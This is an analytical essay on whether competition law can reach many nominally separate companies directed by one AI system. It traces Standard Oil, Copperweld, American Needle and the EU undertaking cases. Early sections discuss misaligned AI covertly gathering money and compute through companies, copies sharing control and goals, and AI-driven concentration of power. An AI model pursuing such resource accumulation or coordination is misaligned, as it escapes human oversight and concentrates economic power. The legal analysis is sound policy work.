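# Competition law as a check on economic power directed by AI

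## The rules of competition law and the problem of companies directed by one AI

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, bars firms from agreeing not to compete, abusing their power over a market, and merging when the merger would harm competition. The United States has had a federal competition statute since 1890, and the countries that became the European Union have had common rules since the 1950s. These laws reflect a preference for markets over central planning. *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (Crane, 2024) gives the economist Friedrich Hayek's classic argument for this preference. Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could hold all the knowledge an economy runs on, and that competition avoids this problem because it is "decentralized planning by many separate persons", whom competition law is supposed to keep separate.

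Suppose a hundred companies are separate only on paper. They have different names and different registered owners. One hauls freight, another runs dental clinics, and several sell petrol, a few of them in the same town. They pay their taxes and obey the law about as well as other companies do. But one AI system makes all their decisions, including what to charge, whom to hire, which supplier to drop and where to put the profits. The owners sign whatever it sends them. Competition law may not reach the economic power that this AI directs. Legislators wrote the rules for identifiable firms that compete or collude, and that hurt their customers when they collude. It isn't obvious that the hundred companies fit that description.

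### Why lawful accumulation worries some researchers

The example matters because some people expect AI systems to gather money for ends of their own. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend the "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all compute (processing capacity) whatever its goal, because it cannot run without compute. By a "goal" they mean that the system behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs. The thesis builds on instrumental convergence, the older idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. So a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers and users wanted, has a reason to get rich. It could do this through a profitable company, which carries much less risk of discovery than theft.

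Arbel and colleagues think the law should make use of this. They propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run, with a digital certificate attached to everything it does. An AI that can build up assets legally has less to gain from going rogue, and a court can see those assets and confiscate them. They answer the objection that such companies would slowly take over the economy by arguing that someone will receive the returns from automation in any case, quite possibly the few firms that develop AI, and that governments can tax an A-corp. They also expect there to be many A-corps, which would check one another.

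The expectation that a hundred A-corps would check one another is doubtful, because they would do so only if their goals differed. By the proposal's own logic, an AI manager should share control only with AIs whose goals match its own, and the obvious candidate seems to be a copy of itself.

The same outcome can also come about without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy in which AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers, step by step, because each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. People lose influence over the economy as it stops depending on them, and economic power then turns into political influence.

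Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that feedback in such scenarios only ever makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe while nobody resists or organises. That seems fair. A competition authority that broke up a network of AI-run companies would be the sort of check that the scenario leaves out, provided that it had the legal power to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates these outcomes about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, and adds that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good. But a hundred companies under one AI is itself a case of concentrated power, so this reply does little to make the example less worrying.

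The direct evidence is still thin. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents produced things, traded and negotiated over opportunities without being given economic instructions. But the experimenters had built a world in which agents needed energy to keep operating, which strongly pushed them to acquire things. It is also unclear whether owners would notice such behaviour and stop it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) offers a theoretical model in which a firm loses income when its AI agents divert some of their capacity away from production, so the firm has some reason to watch them. But where the diversion also harms other firms, investors bear only part of the loss and may tolerate too much diversion.

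### Central direction, copies acting alike, shared supplier

Saying that one AI directs several companies can mean different things, and the legal answer depends on which is meant. The first difficulty is deciding how many AIs there are. Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that is asked to speed up a home internet connection and launches seventeen copies of itself. They ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The same question arises when copies of an AI direct different companies.

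Under central direction, one AI system gives orders to many separate companies. For example, two petrol stations in the same town might get their prices from a single running system, which has access to the prices it has given both.

When separate companies each use their own copy of one model, the copies can make similar choices without any contact, because they had the same training and face the same situation. An investigator who searched every server would find no messages between the copies.

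The most familiar arrangement is a shared supplier, where competing firms take decisions or advice from one provider's model and their human managers can overrule it. Competition authorities already worry about this. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for a meeting of such authorities, lists "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which rivals coordinate through a common third party rather than directly, as one concern. It also raises the question of who is liable when a system that optimises on its own arrives at an unlawful result.

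### The three branches of the law

The branch that deals with agreements is the oldest. Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, outlaws any contract, combination (a trust, for instance) or conspiracy that restrains trade between states or with other countries. A corporation that breaks it faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million and ten years in prison. (Read literally, the section would outlaw half of ordinary business, since every contract restrains somebody. American courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints.)

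The European counterpart is Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. It covers agreements between "undertakings", decisions by associations of undertakings, and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Prohibited agreements are void, but the article exempts agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical progress, and also let consumers share in the benefit.

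A case under either text needs a defendant. The Sherman Act applies to a "person", which Congress defined to include corporations and associations. Oxford University Press' student guide *Article 101 TFEU* defines an undertaking as a legal or natural person engaged in commercial activity. Software as such is neither a person nor an undertaking, so a case about the hundred companies would have to name the companies or the humans behind them. Identifying a defendant may become harder. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes "strategic ownership dissolution", in which people design an autonomous AI business so that nobody can trace it to an owner, and suggests paying bounties to whoever captures such a business.

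An agreement also requires at least two separate firms. If a court decides that several companies are a single firm, nothing they arrange among themselves counts as an agreement. American and European law each have their own tests for deciding this.

Another branch of competition law covers the power of single firms. Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it a crime to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of interstate or foreign trade. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits one or more undertakings from abusing a dominant position (reprinted in European Commission, 2014). Dominance means substantial market power, and the nearest American term is monopoly power. A firm breaks these rules if it gets or keeps such power by improper means, such as shutting out rivals. In Europe, a dominant firm also breaks them if it exploits its customers. Both provisions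 allow a firm to be big, or even a monopolist, so a firm that wins its market with a better product has done nothing wrong.

Merger review assesses likely future effects, while the other branches of competition law mostly assess past conduct. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids anyone to acquire shares or assets where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly" in any line of commerce in any section of the country (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). It exempts people who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them to lessen competition. According to *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*, a Texas Law Review article, federal enforcers have in recent years brought more cases under this section than under any other antitrust provision. The European test is whether a merger would "significantly impede effective competition", in particular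 by creating or strengthening a dominant position. This wording is from the Commission's proposal for the current regulation, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*.

Europe did not adopt a merger regulation until 1989. *Merger Control* (Max-EuP 2012) explains that Article 101 applies to a merger only if the firms stay independent of each other afterwards, and most mergers end that independence. According to the 1989 regulation's preamble (EUR-Lex), the two treaty articles could not cover every harmful operation. Lawmakers therefore created a separate instrument for firms that come under common control, but a transaction has to trigger it. An AI that runs a hundred companies because each owner switched it on may never have bought a share in any of them.

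### Tacit collusion

The hardest case for the rules on agreements is an old one, and it needs no computers.

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each buys petrol at €1.50 a litre and sells it at €1.70. Drivers buy 1,000 litres an hour in total and always choose the cheaper station, so at equal prices each station sells 500 litres and makes €100 an hour. If the first station cuts its price to €1.69, it sells all 1,000 litres and makes €190 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Each station then sells 500 litres and makes €95 an hour, €5 less than before the cut. If the rival takes an hour to match, the first station gains €90 and loses it over the next eighteen hours. If the rival takes a minute, the first station gains only €1.50 and loses it in eighteen minutes.

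Both owners can work this out, so neither cuts prices. The same reasoning lets them raise prices. One owner posts €1.75 and, if the other doesn't follow, returns to the old price by lunchtime. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to one another. Drivers may end up paying what they would pay under a cartel.

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether "agreement" should cover tacit collusion. In Crane's account of the two classic positions, Donald Turner proposed a narrow definition in 1962, while Richard Posner argued in 1969 that the antitrust laws could be used against tacit as well as explicit collusion. American courts have mostly sided with Turner, and parallel prices alone do not prove a conspiracy. The European concept of a concerted practice is looser, but it too requires some contact between the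 firms. This caution is reasonable because it is hard to say what a judge would order the firms to do, when petrol stations, for example, can hardly avoid seeing the prices across the road.

Software makes the problem worse, partly because it acts quickly, as the eighteen minutes suggest. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, reports that independent AI agents in repeated pricing games have kept prices above the competitive level. It also cites real-world evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

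The petrol stations depend on repeated competition, because a rival's later response is what makes a price cut unprofitable. Programs that can read each other's source code may be able to cooperate without the prospect of a later response, which has no human equivalent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. A program with the rule "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, otherwise defect" can cooperate with an identical program in a single round, and neither side gains by switching to a different program. Two companies that run copies of one model are much closer to this position than two human owners are, though neither copy necessarily knows what program the other company runs.

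### Consumers, markets and the whole economy

Whether any of this counts as harm depends on the goals of competition law, which remain in dispute. Since the late 1970s, the dominant American view has been the consumer welfare standard, under which courts judge conduct by whether buyers pay more, get less or get something worse. An older view holds that the law should also disperse economic power, because whoever directs enough of a country's commerce is a political danger even if prices are low. Crane lists both among the disputed goals, along with protecting small business and several others.

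The choice matters a lot for the hundred companies. An AI that puts growth ahead of margins could undercut its rivals for years. Its customers would welcome the low prices, so a court applying the consumer welfare standard would struggle to find anything wrong.

The Harvard and Chicago Schools both argued about the structure of particular markets, so even the stricter Harvard School did not address aggregate concentration. The Harvard School, which dominated American policy from the 1950s to the 1970s, distrusted concentration as such and wanted to stop it early, through tough merger rules and even action against monopolies that had done nothing wrong. The Chicago School, which largely displaced it, thought that concentrated markets often worked well and that authorities could deal with bad conduct when it occurred. Market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level or quality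 below it, exists only in a defined market, while aggregate concentration is the share of a whole economy's assets or output under common direction, whatever the share in any one market.

An AI can direct more of the economy than a monopolist does without being able to raise prices in any market. Suppose an economy has a hundred markets of equal size, and an AI directs one company with a 4% share in each. None of these companies can raise prices, because customers would go elsewhere, but the AI directs 4% of the economy's output. A monopolist that holds the whole of one market directs only 1%, yet it is the one that a competition authority would investigate.

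Renta already draws this distinction about human owners in *Not Just a Few Companies, But a Few Individuals*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. The post separates the monopoly power of the big technology companies from the less familiar problem of a few individuals holding that corporate power. Renta blames the second problem partly on changes in state corporate law that strengthened insiders against other shareholders, and antitrust authorities do not enforce corporate law. A few countries do regulate economic power across many markets at once, and South Korea has gone further than most.

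## The Standard Oil trust, 1882 to 1911

American antitrust law began with a group of separate companies, all in or around the oil business, under one directing body. In the 1880s, nine trustees with an office in New York ran some forty firms that refined, shipped and sold petroleum under different names in different states. Americans called the arrangement a trust, which gave antitrust law its name.

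### How the trust worked

John D. Rockefeller and his partners set up the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. The United States* (1911) records the government's allegation that within two years the partners had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries, and that by 1882 they controlled 90% of the country's oil business. They left the business divided among separate companies, with some refineries going to affiliated firms and others staying in the names of their old owners, who had quietly become Standard shareholders.

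This left the partners with many companies to run as one business. In 1879 they tried placing the shares with three trustees, but according to EBSCO's *Standard Oil Trust is Organized*, the trustees had no real power to direct anybody, and the group relied on occasional meetings of its leaders. A new agreement, apparently the work of the company lawyer Samuel Dodd, solved the problem. Forty-one shareholders and three trustees signed it on 2 January 1882, according to Kotani's *The Growth and Reorganization of Refining Capacity around the Formation Period* (1998).

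The trust agreement covered all the shareholders of fourteen companies and partnerships, and some of the shareholders of twenty-six more. They handed their shares to nine trustees, including Rockefeller, and received trust certificates in exchange. Someone who gave up Ohio company stock with a face value of $50,000 got $50,000 of certificates. The certificates paid dividends from the group's pooled earnings, so their holders no longer had any reason to care whether the Ohio company did better than the Pennsylvania one.

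The trustees now legally owned the shares and voted them. They could choose the directors of any company in which they held a majority, and could choose themselves. The agreement required them to supervise the companies in the interest of the certificate holders, who elected the trustees. A supplement signed two days later let the trustees decide whether and when a company should transfer its property to one of the main Standard companies. Until then, each company kept its name, plant and separate legal existence.

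The journalist Ida Tarbell, who did more than anyone to turn the public against Standard Oil, admired how well this worked. A chapter of her history of the company, republished by The Observatory as *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, describes trustees who ran the business like partners and had a news-gathering organisation to bring them any useful information. Rockefeller also made his own managers compete with each other.

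Other industries soon copied the device. *Industrial combinations and trusts*, a collection of the original documents, lists a cotton oil trust of about 85 firms in 1884, and whisky, lead and sugar trusts in 1887.

### Ohio sues its own company

Outsiders knew little about the agreement until a New York State Senate investigation revealed it in 1888. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, another of Tarbell's chapters, relates that Ohio's attorney general then sued the Standard Oil Company of Ohio and persisted although several people urged him to drop the case.

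The company argued that it had not signed the trust agreement. Its shareholders had signed as individuals, concerning their own shares. Since a corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders, the company argued, their private arrangements did not involve it.

The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Standard Oil Co*, decided in March 1892. It called the separate legal person a useful fiction, which courts should ignore when people use it to hide what they are doing. It reasoned that a corporation could no more defy the people behind it than a house could defy its owner. The share register showed that those people were the nine trustees, who held 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares, and its directors, who held the other seven, one each.

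The judges held that the agreement was unlawful because Ohio law required directors to run a company for its own shareholders and for the purpose stated in its charter. This company was controlled from New York for the benefit of a trust that aimed at a virtual monopoly. Standard argued that the trust had made oil better and cheaper. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said the law should be based on what monopolies usually do. They also said that, whatever the effect on prices, a republic should not want a society where a few men are employers and nearly everyone else is a servant.

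The Ohio Supreme Court's order was mild. A five-year time limit protected the company's charter, so the court left the company in existence but forbade it to carry out the agreement, pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote.

The court's approach would partly help against the hundred AI-run companies, because a judge who followed it would look past the registered names. But the approach relied on the assumption that people decide everything a corporation does, and a judge would find that the owner of each of these companies had signed the papers without deciding what was in them.

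### "In the form of trust or otherwise"

Congress had passed the Sherman Act in 1890, before the Ohio judges ruled. The Act's ban on restraints of trade covers any "combination in the form of trust or otherwise". Rockefeller's device was a trust, but the words "or otherwise" turned out to matter more, because the device soon changed.

The U.S. Supreme Court concluded from the debates in Congress that the main cause of the Act was the "vast accumulation of wealth" in the hands of corporations and individuals, and a widespread belief that the trusts would use their power to oppress people. Justice Harlan, who wrote separately in the 1911 case, recalled a fear of "another kind of slavery", in which a few people would control the entire business of the country. This fear of aggregate concentration extended well beyond oil prices. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, argues that it has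 been constant in American history. In her account, policymakers had difficulty guarding against the political and economic dangers of big firms without punishing those that had grown large by innovating.

But Congress did not write this fear into the Act, which has no rule about how much of the economy one group of people may direct. Standard Oil was still an easy target, because nearly all its companies were in one industry, where common direction also meant a monopoly.

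### The holding company and the 1911 judgment

After the Ohio ruling, the trustees appeared to dissolve the trust. They controlled 84 companies and transferred their shares in 64 of them to the other 20. The federal government later called this a sham, alleging that the 20 companies virtually belonged to the trustees, their families and their associates. In 1897 Ohio's attorney general went back to court, complaining that the trust still existed.

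In 1899 the group reorganized under a holding company, which is a company that controls others by owning their shares. The group amended the charter of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey to let it buy and hold shares in other companies, and raised the company's capital from $10 million to $110 million. The New Jersey company then issued about $97 million of its own stock in exchange for the shares of the group's other companies. Rockefeller and his associates had a majority on its board.

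The federal government sued in 1906, and the case produced a record of about twelve thousand pages. Standard's lawyers argued that the 1899 exchange could not have restrained competition because there had never been any. They said the companies had the same shareholders and were parts of one business, so it was "a fiction to say that they are potentially competitive". This argument treated the companies as one because of their common shareholders, whereas the defence in Ohio had been that a company and its shareholders were quite separate.

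The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in May 1911. It agreed with the lower court that the exchange of shares was an unlawful combination under Section 1 and also monopolisation under Section 2. The lower court had found that the New Jersey company directed its subsidiaries so that none competed with another, and that their trade was "all managed as that of a single person". The group had divided the country into districts and given each to one company. For the justices, putting so many companies under one owner was enough to raise a presumption that the group meant to dominate the industry, and its conduct since the 1870s made the presumption conclusive. (The rule that only unreasonable restraints are unlawful also comes from this judgment.)

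This outcome depended much more on the documents than on the legal form. The trust agreement, the share registers and the amended charter showed who directed the companies, so nobody had to infer it from the price of kerosene. An AI system that sent orders to a hundred companies might leave a similar record in its logs, if somebody kept them, but copies of a system acting alike would not.

American courts have since become more receptive to Standard's argument about common ownership, and now accept a version of it for parent companies and their subsidiaries.

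### Thirty-four companies with the same shareholders

The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri set the terms of the break-up in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (1909), and the Supreme Court upheld the decree with small changes. The decree barred the New Jersey company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or using those shares to influence them, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends. The judges had evidently studied the group's history, because they also forbade the defendants to place control of the companies in a new trustee or to use "any similar device". The decree also prohibited agreements among the companies about prices, output or management, even unspoken ones.

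The justices gave the group at least six months to comply, instead of thirty days. They also struck out a ban on its interstate trade in the meantime, because halting so much of the oil business might have hurt the public. According to EBSCO, the New Jersey company gave up 33 major subsidiaries. Including the parent brings the count to the commonly cited 34.

The decree let the New Jersey company distribute its subsidiaries' shares "ratably", meaning in proportion, to its own shareholders, and did not make anyone sell to outsiders. A person with 10% of the New Jersey company kept that stake and also received 10% of its holding in each of the other 33 companies. Twelve men had controlled a majority of the New Jersey stock, according to Time's *The Standard Oil*. Since the New Jersey company had owned practically all the stock of most of its subsidiaries, the same twelve men would have held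 majorities in most of the successors after the break-up.

### Whether the successors competed

At least a dozen years after the 1911 breakup, *Time*, which was founded in 1923, wrote that the Standard companies were not legally combined "but practically they act as one corporation". This was a journalist's judgment, and economists have since examined the figures.

The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025) argues that the justices decided the case wrongly. Rockefeller was worth about $300 million at the time of the judgment and more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The price of gasoline rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913. These figures cast doubt on the view that the break-up promptly ended a monopoly, but they don't show that the successors colluded. Growing demand could also have raised the price, since Americans were buying cars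 and gasoline sales had overtaken kerosene sales in 1910.

*Titan Agonistes* (2004), by the economist Michael Reksulak and colleagues, tested several explanations for Rockefeller's good fortune, including that investors expected the remedy to fail, and found them all deficient. The study also found no statistically significant abnormal returns (movements in the value of Standard's shares beyond what one would otherwise expect) around the main events of the case. Shareholders apparently did not think the break-up would cost them much, though it remains unclear why.

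It is also hard to say how much competition the judgment could have restored. The Cato Institute points out that Standard's share of refining had already fallen from as much as 90% to less than 70%, as new oil fields opened and rivals such as Texaco and Gulf appeared. Kotani reports that independent refiners had gained ground even in the trust's first years, with their share of capacity growing from 9% to 23% between 1881 and 1884. Simply comparing the industry before and after 1911 would therefore credit the break-up with a decline that began much earlier.

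Comanor and Scherer (1995), in *Rewriting History*, got around this problem by comparing oil with steel, where the dominant firm, United States Steel, was not broken up. They compared the two industries' market shares, productivity, plant sizes, price-cost margins and net exports from 1899 to 1939. The industries did not differ much for some time after 1911. By the 1930s, competition in oil refining had intensified, and the Standard companies had stopped losing market share. Competition in steel stayed mild, while United States Steel kept its prices high enough to shelter its rivals and steadily lost business to them. Comanor and Scherer conclude that the break-up did little harm in the short run and clear good in the long run.

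This is the best evidence in favour of the break-up, but it compares only two industries, and one of them had the motor car. The sceptics and the defenders actually agree about the early years, when little changed. They disagree about whether the later competition came from the judgment or would have arrived anyway. If the judgment did help, it took something like twenty years. A plausible reason is that shareholdings scatter slowly, as owners die or sell. (Whether rivals with the same shareholders really compete is once again a live question, now because of large investment funds.)

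One episode suggests that the break-up mattered sooner than that. William Burton, a chemist at what became Standard Oil of Indiana, developed thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the gasoline refiners could get from a barrel of crude. Headquarters thought building it at full scale was foolhardy, and Burton got approval only once the Indiana company was independent. The other successors then copied the process. The Cato Institute tells this story to show that big organisations are slow to use their own discoveries. The story also supports the break-up, because Indiana's managers no longer needed permission from New York, even though the shareholders were the same people as before.

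The decree therefore gave the companies separate managers but left them with the same owners, so the same people could still have elected every company's directors. If a court split up a network of AI-run companies but let the same AI run every piece, the companies would not even have separate managers.

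## Copperweld: when several companies count as one firm

In 1911 Standard Oil argued in the Supreme Court that companies with the same shareholders had no competition between them to restrain, and lost. In 1984 Copperweld, which owned a Chicago steel-tube maker, won in the same court with a narrower version of that argument. The ruling matters for companies directed by one AI because a court must decide whether they count as one firm or several before it can consider what they agreed to.

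### A steel-tube maker and its parent

Copperweld Corporation bought the Regal Tube business in 1972 and put it into a new, wholly owned subsidiary. David Grohne, who had run Regal before the sale, set up a competitor called Independence Tube and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier, Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a warning letter, and two days later Yoder backed out. Independence found another supplier but started production nine months later than it could have. It sued, and a jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired but that Yoder had not joined them. The jury set damages at about $2.5 million, which the court tripled.

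This left a conspiracy whose only members were a parent company and its subsidiary. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to three. It held that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, although several of its older decisions had suggested that they could.

Chief Justice Burger began his opinion by explaining why Congress treated joint conduct more strictly than the conduct of one firm. When independent firms agree to act together, the market loses separate decision-makers, and economic power that had served different interests is suddenly combined. A parent's order to its subsidiary has no such effect, because the subsidiary was always supposed to serve its only shareholder. Burger compared the two companies to a team of horses with a single driver. He considered it irrelevant how closely the parent controlled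 the subsidiary day to day, since it could take full control at any moment.

Burger also thought the opposite rule would put form above substance. Regal had spent four years as a division of its previous owner, with no legal existence of its own, and nothing suggested that becoming a company made it more dangerous to competition. If the law punished subsidiaries but not divisions, businesses would turn their subsidiaries into divisions. The distiller Seagram had done this after losing a case in 1951.

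For a wholly owned subsidiary, then, the share register is enough to show control. The jury had weighed whether Copperweld and Regal had separate managers, offices, clients and bank accounts, but the ruling made those facts irrelevant. The justices declined to say what happens when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*, a University of Chicago student's comment from the early 2000s, reports that the case law was clear only for wholly owned subsidiaries.

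The ruling did not overturn the Standard Oil judgment. Burger reasoned that the trust and the holding company had brought previously independent firms together to lessen competition, so the combination was itself the offence. He read a 1947 taxi case the same way. Morris Markin controlled taxi companies in four cities, most of them once independent, and the government alleged that he had bought them to restrain trade. People who come under common control through an unlawful scheme cannot use that control as a defence.

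### Thirty-two football teams

In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an apparently single firm was really many. Lindsay (2019), in *American Needle Ten Years Later*, points out that this reversed the question in the earlier cases, which was whether apparently separate companies were really one.

The league's 32 teams have separate owners. In 1963 they formed a company to license their names and logos, and in 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licences. The company then gave Reebok the sole right to make caps for all 32 teams for ten years. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence as a result, sued. The league argued that its teams were a single firm for licensing, with the joint company as the "single driver". Two lower courts accepted this argument, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it.

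Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*, wrote the opinion. The test is whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", so that the market loses independent centres of decision. A judge must look at how the parties actually operate, not at whether they share a name or seem like one firm "in any metaphysical sense".

Each team had its own owner and managers, owned its own trademarks and could have gone back to selling them on its own. The joint company shared most of its revenue equally among the teams, and Stevens admitted that this made the question harder to decide. But each team still had its own profits at stake when it voted. If sharing profits were enough, he wrote, any cartel could escape the law by setting up a joint company to sell its members' products. He added that a cartel generally works better under a single management,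 because its members are less likely to break their agreement.

The justices decided only that Section 1 applied. They sent the case back for a lower court to judge whether the arrangement was reasonable, so the league could still win.

The same opinion describes a 1975 ruling that is closer to a case of control without ownership. An Atlanta bank, Citizens and Southern, ran several suburban banks as branches in all but name. It owned as much of their stock as the law allowed, and friendly investors held much of the rest. The suburban banks used its logo and services, and it closely supervised how they were run. The justices based their decision on the economic substance of the arrangement rather than on the shareholdings. Nobody had set up these banks to compete with one another, so Section 1 did not require them to compete.

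### The European economic unit

European judges reach similar results by interpreting the word "undertaking". In the 1991 *Höfner* case, about a public employment agency, the European Court of Justice defined an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it is financed (definition reproduced in the legal database Lexploria). Several companies can be one undertaking if together they form one economic unit.

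The European Court of Justice's *Viho Europe BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996) shows the effect of treating several companies as one firm. The British company Parker Pen sold its pens through wholly owned subsidiaries in several countries and told each to keep to its own territory. When Viho, a Dutch wholesaler, wanted to buy from the German subsidiary, its request would have gone back to the Dutch one. Viho complained that this carved up the common market. The court accepted that the policy might do so and might hurt outsiders, but held that the ban on agreements could not apply inside a group whose subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide what they did, and that only the rules on dominance could.

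Parker also had independent distributors. One of them, the German firm Herlitz, had accepted an export ban in its contract with Parker. The European Commission fined Parker 700,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) and Herlitz 40,000 for that agreement. So Parker was fined for agreeing with an independent distributor on much the same restriction that it could lawfully impose on its own subsidiaries.

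The evidence of control in *Viho* included much more than share ownership. A team of three directors controlled the subsidiaries' sales targets, margins, costs, cash flow and inventory. It also chose their product range, monitored their advertising and issued directives on prices and discounts.

A company may also want to be counted as separate from its subsidiaries, as in the European Court of Justice case *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). Subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group Akzo Nobel had joined a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin that farmers add to animal feed. The Commission held the parent jointly liable for a fine of €20.99 million, although the parent had not taken part, and the judges upheld this. They said a subsidiary belongs to the same undertaking as its parent when it does not decide its own conduct on the market but carries out the parent's instructions "in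 all material respects". If the parent owns all the shares, the Commission may presume this, and the parent has to prove otherwise. If the parent owns only some of the shares, the Commission must rely on the economic, organisational and legal links between the companies, which the judges refused to list in full.

Fines can be larger than this one, because European law caps them at 10% of the undertaking's total turnover, and Akzo Nobel's worldwide turnover was €13 billion. When a group counts as one firm, the ban on agreements between firms does not cover agreements among its members, but the whole group is liable, with all its assets, if one member conspires with an outsider.

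If one company controlled by an AI breaks competition law, the AI's other companies may not all be liable. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021), a press release on a dispute over two lorries, which companies count as one undertaking depends on the subject of the agreement at issue. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought the lorries from a subsidiary of Daimler, which had belonged to a lorry cartel. Sumal could claim damages from the subsidiary if it proved both that the subsidiary was linked to Daimler and that the subsidiary's business was connected with the subject of the cartel's agreement. On this reasoning, drivers overcharged by petrol stations that an AI controls could probably not claim damages from dental clinics controlled by the same AI.

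### Control by software

No court has ruled on companies that are directed by software but not linked by shares or contracts, so any answer has to be inferred from cases about parent companies, football teams and pen sellers.

Under central direction, one AI system might set the prices of two petrol stations in the same town with different registered owners. In the American cases, the courts look for one centre of decision and one pool of economic interest, which usually go together. The stations clearly have one centre of decision, but whether they have one pool of interest depends on where the profits go. If each owner keeps the profits of his own station, the stations resemble the football teams, and two separate businesses have stopped competing through the AI. If the AI decides where the profits go and pays each owner a fixed fee for signing, neither owner cares which station sells more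 petrol, and the stations look more like Copperweld and Regal.

But even with the fixed fee, the arrangement differs from *Copperweld* because the AI has no legal right to control the stations. A parent has that right over its subsidiary, whether or not it uses it. Either owner could end the AI's control by ignoring its next message. In *American Needle*, the justices gave weight to the fact that any team could go back to selling its own licences at any time. An American court would therefore probably count the stations as two firms, at least while the owners can still take back control.

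A European court might more easily find that the companies are one firm, because it asks whether a company decides its own conduct. A station that gets every price from the same system as its rival does not decide its own prices. Organisational links count as evidence, and shared software is arguably such a link. *Akzo Nobel* also quotes a lower court's definition of an undertaking as a unitary organisation of "personal, tangible and intangible elements" with a long-term economic aim. A hundred companies and their AI fit that definition rather well.

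In the European cases, the courts nevertheless assume that a legal person heads the unit. Even if a judge read "any entity" widely enough to include a computer program, the Commission would have to address its fine to a legal person. It could perhaps choose the company that rents the servers, if there is one. Without such a company, the judge would have to find that two businesses form one unit although neither controls the other and no third firm controls both.

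The ownership problem has already come up in Italy, where Unilever sold ice cream to bars and beach resorts through 150 independent distributors. The distributors made the bars promise to buy only from Unilever. The Italian competition authority fined Unilever about €60.7 million for abuse of dominance, on the theory that Unilever and its distributors were one economic entity. Clifford Chance's *The ECJ clarifies the imputation of liability and treatment of exclusivity* (2023) calls the resulting question novel because Unilever owned no part of the distributors.

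The European Court of Justice left that question unanswered in *Unilever Italia Mkt. Operations Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza* (2023). It held instead that a dominant producer is responsible for its distributors' conduct if they are carrying out a policy that the producer decided alone, whether or not they belong to the same undertaking. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Rantos, had been willing to go further. According to Araujo Boyd's *Unilever (case C-680/20) and the notion of undertaking* (2023), Rantos seemed to accept that contracts alone might create a single unit in limited circumstances, if the companies clearly acted as one and the leading company had power over the others. Araujo Boyd preferred the Court's caution, partly because a supplier and distributors that counted as one firm might escape the ban on agreements altogether.

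The ice cream rule lets an authority act against whoever issues the instructions without first deciding how many firms there are. But it covers only a dominant firm, and it too requires that a firm issued the instructions.

If the stations instead use separate copies that act alike, they seem to be separate firms under both tests. No one instructs both stations, since each copy decides only for its own. *American Needle* requires the judge to look at interests and at how the businesses operate, which rules out, or at least makes irrelevant, the argument that identical copies are one mind. A lawyer might base that argument on Burger's statement that a parent and its subsidiary have one "corporate consciousness". Two copies that each try to maximise their own station's profit are pursuing separate interests, however similar they are. Copies that secretly shared a further goal would be harder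 to classify, because a judge would have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, which none of these cases required.

### One firm or many

If a court finds that the AI's companies are one firm, the ban on agreements no longer applies between them. The AI may then charge the same price at every petrol station it runs, or give each station its own district, as Parker gave each subsidiary its own country. Only the rules on dominance and mergers still apply.

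Burger acknowledged that this leaves a "gap". Two independent stations that each sell 10% of a town's petrol commit a crime if they fix their prices together, and a prosecutor need not prove that anybody paid more. One firm that owns both stations may set both prices as it pleases, because a 20% share is far too small to be a monopoly. Drivers may be equally badly off in both cases. Burger argued that without the gap, judges would have to review every decision a business makes, and that this would make firms compete less boldly.

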